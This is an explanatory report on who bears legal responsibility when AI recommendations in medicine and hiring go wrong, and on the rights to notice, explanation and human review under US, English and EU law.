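Suppose that when a patient is harmed, jurors would blame the doctor in 40% of cases if she followed the AI's advice and 60% if she overrode it. If she thinks the advice has a 10% chance of harming the patient and her own plan has a 5% chance, her legal risk is 4% if she follows the advice and 3% if she overrides it, so her own plan is safer both medically and legally. But if her plan has an 8% chance of causing harm, her legal risk from overriding rises to 4.8%, and she is safer legally if she follows advice she thinks is worse for the patient.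 Legal risk is therefore most likely to make a doctor defer against her own judgment when her doubts about the advice are mild.

### Evidence from doctors and from real claims

In a small experiment, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*) tested whether radiologists act differently when the AI's advice is kept on file. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions. A fake AI gave wrong results on 12 of them. The researchers told the radiologists before one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and before another that they would not.

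When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy patient, the radiologists recommended a follow-up scan in 86.0% of cases if the results stayed on file and 80.5% if they did not. Without AI, they did so in 51.4%. Keeping the results on file made a small difference compared with the wrong flag itself. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight wrong flags, so the 5.5-point gap amounts to about two decisions out of 40. Nobody could sue these radiologists, so a record might matter more in a real hospital.

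Most doctors say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if it conflicted with the AI's, according to the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, although it found only four studies on liability and three on malpractice. In experiments, doctors also reject a good deal of correct advice. If fear of lawsuits pushes them to follow the software, other influences often outweigh it.

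The outcomes of real claims are a reason for caution about the mock jurors' verdicts. An American Medical Association (2026) report cites a study of 6,779 closed claims from US emergency departments and urgent care centres between 2001 and 2015. Of these, 65.9% were dropped or dismissed and only 7.6% went to trial. Juries sided with the defendant in 92.6% of those trials, which means patients won about 38. Mock jurors, by contrast, sided with the patient more than half the time even when there was no AI.

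Real juries hear experts from both sides, and many of the strongest claims probably settle before trial, so the experiments cannot predict how often doctors will lose. Their results could still affect settlements, because a patient can demand more money if lawyers expect a jury to punish the doctor for overriding a correct flag.

These claims don't concern AI, and evidence that does may take years to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over a CT scan came eight years after the technology arrived, and the first over an MRI scan came four years after MRI did, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Most malpractice cases also settle privately. Tacconelli and colleagues write that there are still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. In England, the body that handles claims against the National Health Service (NHS) has received its first claims in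 which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article that Sánchez cites.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human is blamed when a system they barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

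The idea fits some operators better than others. A triage nurse who can move a patient only one level from the software's recommendation, but is still responsible for the final level, fits it almost exactly. A radiologist who reads the scan herself has much more control, so blaming her for missing a visible bleed is not obviously unfair. Blaming her is less fair if the hospital gives her too many scans to check the AI's results properly.

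Doctors expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors' interests in legal cases, warns that British clinicians could bear all legal responsibility for defective AI, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. One reason is that product liability law does not clearly treat AI systems as products.

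The main argument for keeping doctors responsible is that it keeps them attentive. The doctor is often the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and a doctor who could never be liable for following a recommendation would have less reason to check it for flaws.

This argument matters for a proposal that the American Medical Association adopted in November 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the association wants laws to protect doctors from liability if they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. If "as intended" includes checking the recommendation against the patient's condition, doctors would still have a reason to pay attention. If it only means following the manual, the law would protect a doctor who approves every recommendation.

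But holding doctors responsible encourages them to pay attention only if doing so reduces their risk of blame. A radiologist who examines a flagged scan carefully and rejects the flag may face more blame than one who orders a follow-up without looking. Courts could lessen this problem by giving weight to how the doctor reached the decision, as the mock jurors did when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

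### Doctor, hospital and manufacturer in US law

US malpractice law requires a doctor to act as a reasonable doctor would in the circumstances, a standard that traditionally depends on what other doctors do. AI makes this standard harder to apply because only some doctors use it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for disregarding a correct one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that, as tools improve, a doctor might even be negligent for not consulting one.

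The hospital that employs the doctor can also be sued. The American Medical Association wants to go further and make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product. This would place responsibility with whoever chose the product, and a hospital can test a tool on thousands of patients, which no single doctor can do.

The manufacturer may be harder to sue because a doctor stands between it and the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, explain this through the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug or device maker that adequately warns the doctor about a risk does not also have to warn the patient. The doctrine may protect the developer of software that advises doctors, but it would not protect one whose chatbot advises patients directly.

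Some scholars doubt that a doctor can be a meaningful intermediary if she cannot see how the software reached its answer. Unlike a drug warning about a specific danger, such as a harmful interaction, a general warning that software can make mistakes does not help her identify which recommendation is wrong. The doctrine also covers only failure to warn. A patient could still argue that the software's design was defective, but a court might first have to accept that software is a product. One federal court accepted this for a consumer chatbot in 2025, and the case settled before an appeal.

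The doctor's role can thus protect the developer from liability, unlike in the Workday lawsuit, where the vendor could be liable because employers had allegedly delegated their work to it. A patient can sue the doctor, but may get no compensation for a harmful recommendation if the doctor acted reasonably and the doctrine protects the developer.

### Federal rules on decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely mainly on them. The FDA therefore still regulates an AI that reads brain scans as a device, but software that recommends a treatment from a patient's records may be exempt.

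The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. It had held that exempt software should offer several options. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA does not define that phrase. According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed a statement that software would fail one of the conditions if it supported time-critical decisions.

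The new guidance relies heavily on the doctor's review. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a tool could qualify even if doctors rarely checked its reasons. The experiments with planted errors and explanations suggest that many doctors would miss mistakes even when they had the chance to look. In an emergency, they may have no time to look. The FDA issued the changes without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*), so critics had no formal opportunity to raise these problems beforehand.

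A separate rule, issued by the US health department in 2024, barred hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty falls on the provider even if only the developer knows how the tool works.

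The care programme's cost score did not use race, so checking its inputs for race would not have exposed its bias. The general ban on discrimination could still cover such a tool, but someone would first have to discover the disparity. Strict federal enforcement also seems unlikely while the government is retreating from disparate-impact cases.

### How England divides responsibility

In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital normally claims against the organisation that runs it. NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* says that claims involving AI are far more likely to be brought against the NHS organisation than the developer. NHS Resolution's schemes, which work like insurance, cover negligence by staff, even when the staff used AI in ways their employer had not approved. Hospitals can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if their contract allows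 it.

Negligence still depends mainly on whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did, and whether that view is logical. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that a panel of legal experts thinks this test applies to care involving AI, and that NHS hospital trusts cannot pass their duty of care to anyone else. No court has yet clarified how the test works when a doctor and an AI disagree.

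The English arrangement lets an injured patient claim against an organisation without working out whether the doctor or the software was at fault. It should also weaken a doctor's financial reason to follow a tool she doubts, because her employer's scheme pays the claim. She still has her career to consider, since the regulator that licenses doctors has received complaints about misuse of AI.

NHS Resolution advises staff to record any reasons for following or overriding an AI's recommendation. If a hospital asks for reasons only when a doctor overrides the tool, following it becomes the easier choice, and a patient harmed by wrong advice will find no explanation in the file.

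## Rights to notice, explanation and human review

A written reason for following a recommendation helps an applicant or patient only if they can obtain it and have someone reconsider the case. To challenge a decision, they must know that software scored them, learn why they received that score, and reach a reviewer who is free and able to decide differently. European law grants much of this when software effectively decides alone, and much less when a person makes the final choice. In the United States, the rights depend on the state or city, and few include a review of the decision.

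A weakness in notice, explanation or human review limits how much the other two can help. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 applicants. Fifty learn that it scored them, 20 of those get reasons that reveal the mistake, 10 of those reach a reviewer, and the reviewer reverses six rejections. A perfect reviewer would reverse only four more. With the original reviewer, telling all 100 applicants about the score would lead to six more reversals, if the later steps worked equally well for the additional 50.

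### Finding out about the score

New York City has enforced a notice rule for hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can post this notice on a careers page that applicants may never open. The notice doesn't include applicants' scores, and the employer may keep using a tool that did badly in the audit.

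The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may have broken the law and some may not have been covered, and an applicant can't tell which.

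Enforcement of New York City's law on automated hiring tools has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because people who never saw a notice may not know they have grounds to complain.

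The EU's AI Act would give applicants a broader right to notice. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk, along with emergency triage systems, so the duty would apply even where a recruiter reads every file. But EU member states gave final approval to a postponement in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It has been in force since July, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The high-risk duties for hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

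### When a score is already a decision

Until then, Europeans mostly depend on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is online recruiting without human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

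- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Few employers would fall under Article 22 if they could avoid it by having a person merely sign off on the software's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit-scoring company. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade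 secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected OQ before any bank employee looked at her application. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object.

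According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, this result rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. Reaching the same result for a hiring tool would require a finding about how recruiters behave.

A hypothetical recruiter handles 500 applications. The software recommends 100 applicants and advises against the 400 with low scores, and she agrees with it 95% of the time, overriding it in 25 cases. If she uses all 25 overrides to reject recommended applicants, every low scorer is rejected. If she uses them all to invite low scorers, about 94% of low scorers are rejected. Either share might be described as "almost all".

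But most job applicants are rejected. If the recruiter ignored the scores and picked ten of the 500 at random, about 98% of low scorers would still be rejected. So a rejection rate that would show that a bank relies on a credit score is weak evidence that a recruiter relies on a hiring score. A court would need to compare the rejection rates of low and high scorers, and preferably to know what the recruiter did with the files.

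If a recruiter handles 400 applications without opening the files, the employer can hardly maintain that a person decided, and the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment should apply. It should not apply if she read each file and recorded her own view before seeing the software's score, even if she agreed with the software every time. Many recruiters will fall in between, for example by skimming the files of low scorers for twenty seconds each. The judgment sets no agreement rate or reading time for deciding such cases.

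Hiring software may also involve only two parties. When an employer runs the tool itself, it has the information needed to explain the score, so the court's argument about a gap is weaker. That argument is stronger when a vendor keeps the method secret from the employer, as SCHUFA did from the banks.

Article 22's focus on full automation does not match the risk well. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. An applicant rejected after a recruiter skimmed her file may have fewer rights than one whose file nobody opened, though the automated score could have influenced both decisions equally.

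### What counts as an explanation

When Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the phone company turned a customer down because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to afford the contract. The information she later received suggested instead that her credit standing was very good.

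The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a formula is not enough, because most people could not use it, and a model's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

The court held that a company cannot withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. In the same ruling, the court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret. An expert in the case had proposed that the company disclose a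 list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that the customer's result could be checked against them. A similar comparison could help a job applicant who suspects discrimination.

The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without revealing the whole model.

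The fictional office applicant who scored 68, two points below the threshold of 70, can serve as an example. Suppose the software used this rule:

score = 50 + 4 × years of experience + 5 if she has a certificate − 0.5 × months out of work

She has six years of experience, no certificate and a twelve-month gap, so her score is 50 + 24 − 6 = 68. Each of these statements is a correct counterfactual explanation:

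| What would have been different | Her score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of experience | 72 | Recommend |
| A certificate | 73 | Recommend |
| Eight months out of work instead of twelve | 70 | Recommend |

The first lets her check the file for errors. If she really has eight years of experience, she knows that the file is wrong and that correcting it would have changed the recommendation. The second tells her what she can do before she applies again, though this will help only if the employer keeps the same rule and threshold.

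An employer that gave her only the first two would have told the truth but left out the gap in employment, which lowered her score by six points. If she spent those months in cancer treatment, that deduction may be the fact she most needs for a legal challenge. No counterfactual shows whether experience predicts good work in this job, whether the rule rejects more women than men, or whether the recruiter would have invited her with 72 points. An applicant should therefore ask for every factor that lowered her score, as well as the smallest change that would have raised it above the threshold.

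Article 86 of the AI Act will extend the right to an explanation to decisions that a person makes with the help of software. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask what role the high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This would help the applicant whose recruiter skimmed her file. She could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems have also been postponed, so she cannot count on it before December 2027.

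### A reviewer who can disagree

The GDPR grants a right to human intervention but does not define it in detail, so an employer could count a second recruiter's ten-second look at the same score as a review.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the employer or hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Many hospitals that use TriageGO let nurses change its recommended triage level by only one level, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

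California's privacy regulations include a test of human involvement. The person reviewing the software's output must know how to interpret it, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the regulations treat the software as having replaced the human. From January 2027, larger businesses that use software this way in hiring must notify applicants beforehand and, on request, explain how it worked in their case. Applicants can also opt out, unless the employer offers an appeal to a human or shows that the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

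Whether a recruiter examined the files and could have decided otherwise is a better test of her review than how often she agrees with the recommendations. A recruiter who meets both conditions passes even if she agrees every time, while one who overrides 5% of recommendations at random fails. The test is weak because the employer applies it to itself first, much as in New York, and an applicant who gets no notice has little reason to question the result. Separate California rules, in force since October 2025, at least require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, so evidence should still exist if an applicant sues.

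A law Colorado passed in 2024 would go further, giving people notice before a consequential decision, reasons if the decision went against them, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and its contents have remained in dispute, so anyone in Colorado who wants to rely on one of these rights would need to check the current text.

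### Whether Article 22 has changed

Article 22 has not been amended, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, then moved back towards the existing text. EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An April working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. An organisation could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision, as a further draft from May explains (Council of the EU, 2026).

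That could matter a good deal in hiring. At present, an employer with thirty applications would struggle to argue that automatic rejection is necessary, because somebody could read them. Under the draft, the option of having somebody read them would no longer count against the employer, who would no longer need to involve a person from the start. Rejected applicants could still ask for human review afterwards, but they would have to know that they could.

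The drafts also affect access requests, through which people obtain their own data. The May draft would let organisations refuse a request if they can demonstrate abusive intent, for example when someone hopes to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. Repeated requests would not automatically count as abuse. *Digitaler Omnibus*, an overview by the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Job applicants with a discrimination claim often need their data as evidence, so the definition of abuse could determine whether they get any.

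None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two can begin negotiating only after that.

### Two applicants and two patients

Four fictional examples illustrate what these rights provide in December 2026. Two are job applicants, one in Berlin and one in New York, who were each rejected a few minutes after applying. The other two are patients, one in each city, who are waiting with chest pain after triage software recommended level 4 and a nurse agreed.

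| | Notice that software was used | Reasons | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in Berlin | Yes, if the software effectively decided | Her data, including her score; an explanation if the software effectively decided | Yes, if the software effectively decided |
| Applicant in New York | Yes, if Local Law 144 covers the tool | The published audit and the type and source of the data; no reasons for her own result | No |
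| Patient in Berlin | Yes, if the software effectively decided | A copy of his medical file and other personal data | He can ask staff to reassess him; a right under Article 22 only if the software effectively decided |
| Patient in New York | No general right | A copy of her medical record | A screening examination, and she can ask staff to reassess her |

The applicant in Berlin should start by asking the employer for her data, her score and the name of whoever reviewed her application, though the speed of the rejection suggests that nobody did. The employer normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. But German equal treatment law gives her only two months from the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination, so she may have to make that claim before she sees the data.

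If the employer insists that a recruiter made the decision, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority for free and go to court if it rejects the complaint. OQ took this route, complaining in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. A vacancy will not stay open that long, so an applicant who wins may get an explanation or compensation but is unlikely to get the job.

The applicant in New York can look for the notice and the audit summary on the employer's website, and can ask in writing what data the tool collects and how long the employer keeps it. The notice must tell her how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. She can report a missing notice to the city, which can fine the employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but a fine does not reopen her application. If she suspects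 discrimination, she can file a charge with the EEOC within 300 days or sue. The case against Eightfold could eventually give applicants like her access to their scores.

A reply within a month is useless to the two patients while their pain is getting worse. Both should tell a nurse what has changed and ask for a new assessment. In New York, federal law also requires the hospital to give a proper screening examination to anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for care. Triage alone does not meet this requirement, but the law sets no fixed time limit for the examination.

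Their other rights help mainly after the harm is done. The patient in Berlin can get a first copy of his file for free. The patient in New York can request the records the hospital used to make decisions about her, usually within 30 days. These should include the triage recommendation if it was stored. Either patient could discover that the software had wrongly listed "no known medical problems". Neither hospital has to volunteer that software made a recommendation if a nurse actually decided the triage level. In Berlin, this will change when the AI Act's duties for triage systems begin.

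### Whether human review offers false comfort

Most of these laws treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as judging the quality of a recommendation and overriding the bad ones. The policies then legitimise flawed software, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors. They also shift blame from those who chose the software to the person using it.

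The evidence on hiring supports the first part of his argument, since people who reviewed résumés with moderately biased recommendations reproduced the bias almost exactly. Article 22 illustrates the second, because an employer that adds a recruiter with too little time to read the files may escape the prohibition and the duty to explain without changing its decisions. The SCHUFA judgment limits this tactic only for applicants who can prove how the recruiter worked.

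Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it through legislatures and public consultations. Private employers have no equivalent, so a regulator or a works council would have to take that role.

The case for human review is strongest when the person the decision is about has asked for it. A recruiter approving 400 recommendations has only the information on the screen. A reviewer who hears from an applicant that her file is missing two years of experience has a new fact and a reason to doubt the score. Insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-home refusals that were appealed, which shows that a second look can change many results, even if some reversals had other causes. Green's evidence is mostly about people who routinely supervise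 algorithms, and much less of it concerns reviewers who receive new information.

Reviewing applications on request would also take a manageable amount of time. An average position in the pymetrics data had about 1,000 applications below the threshold. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 168 hours. If 5% of those applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take a little over eight hours. However, as with insurance appeals, the people who ask are not necessarily the ones the software wronged.

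Appeals also cannot replace an audit of all the results, because a single case cannot reveal a disparity between groups. Green's objection therefore supports testing the software instead of relying on people to routinely approve its recommendations, but it gives little reason to abolish appeals.

Employers and hospitals could also test reviewers by mixing some cases with known errors into their normal work, without acting on the decisions made in those test cases. They could record how many errors each reviewer corrects and how many correct recommendations the reviewer overturns. A regulator could ask for these figures before accepting that a human made the decision.
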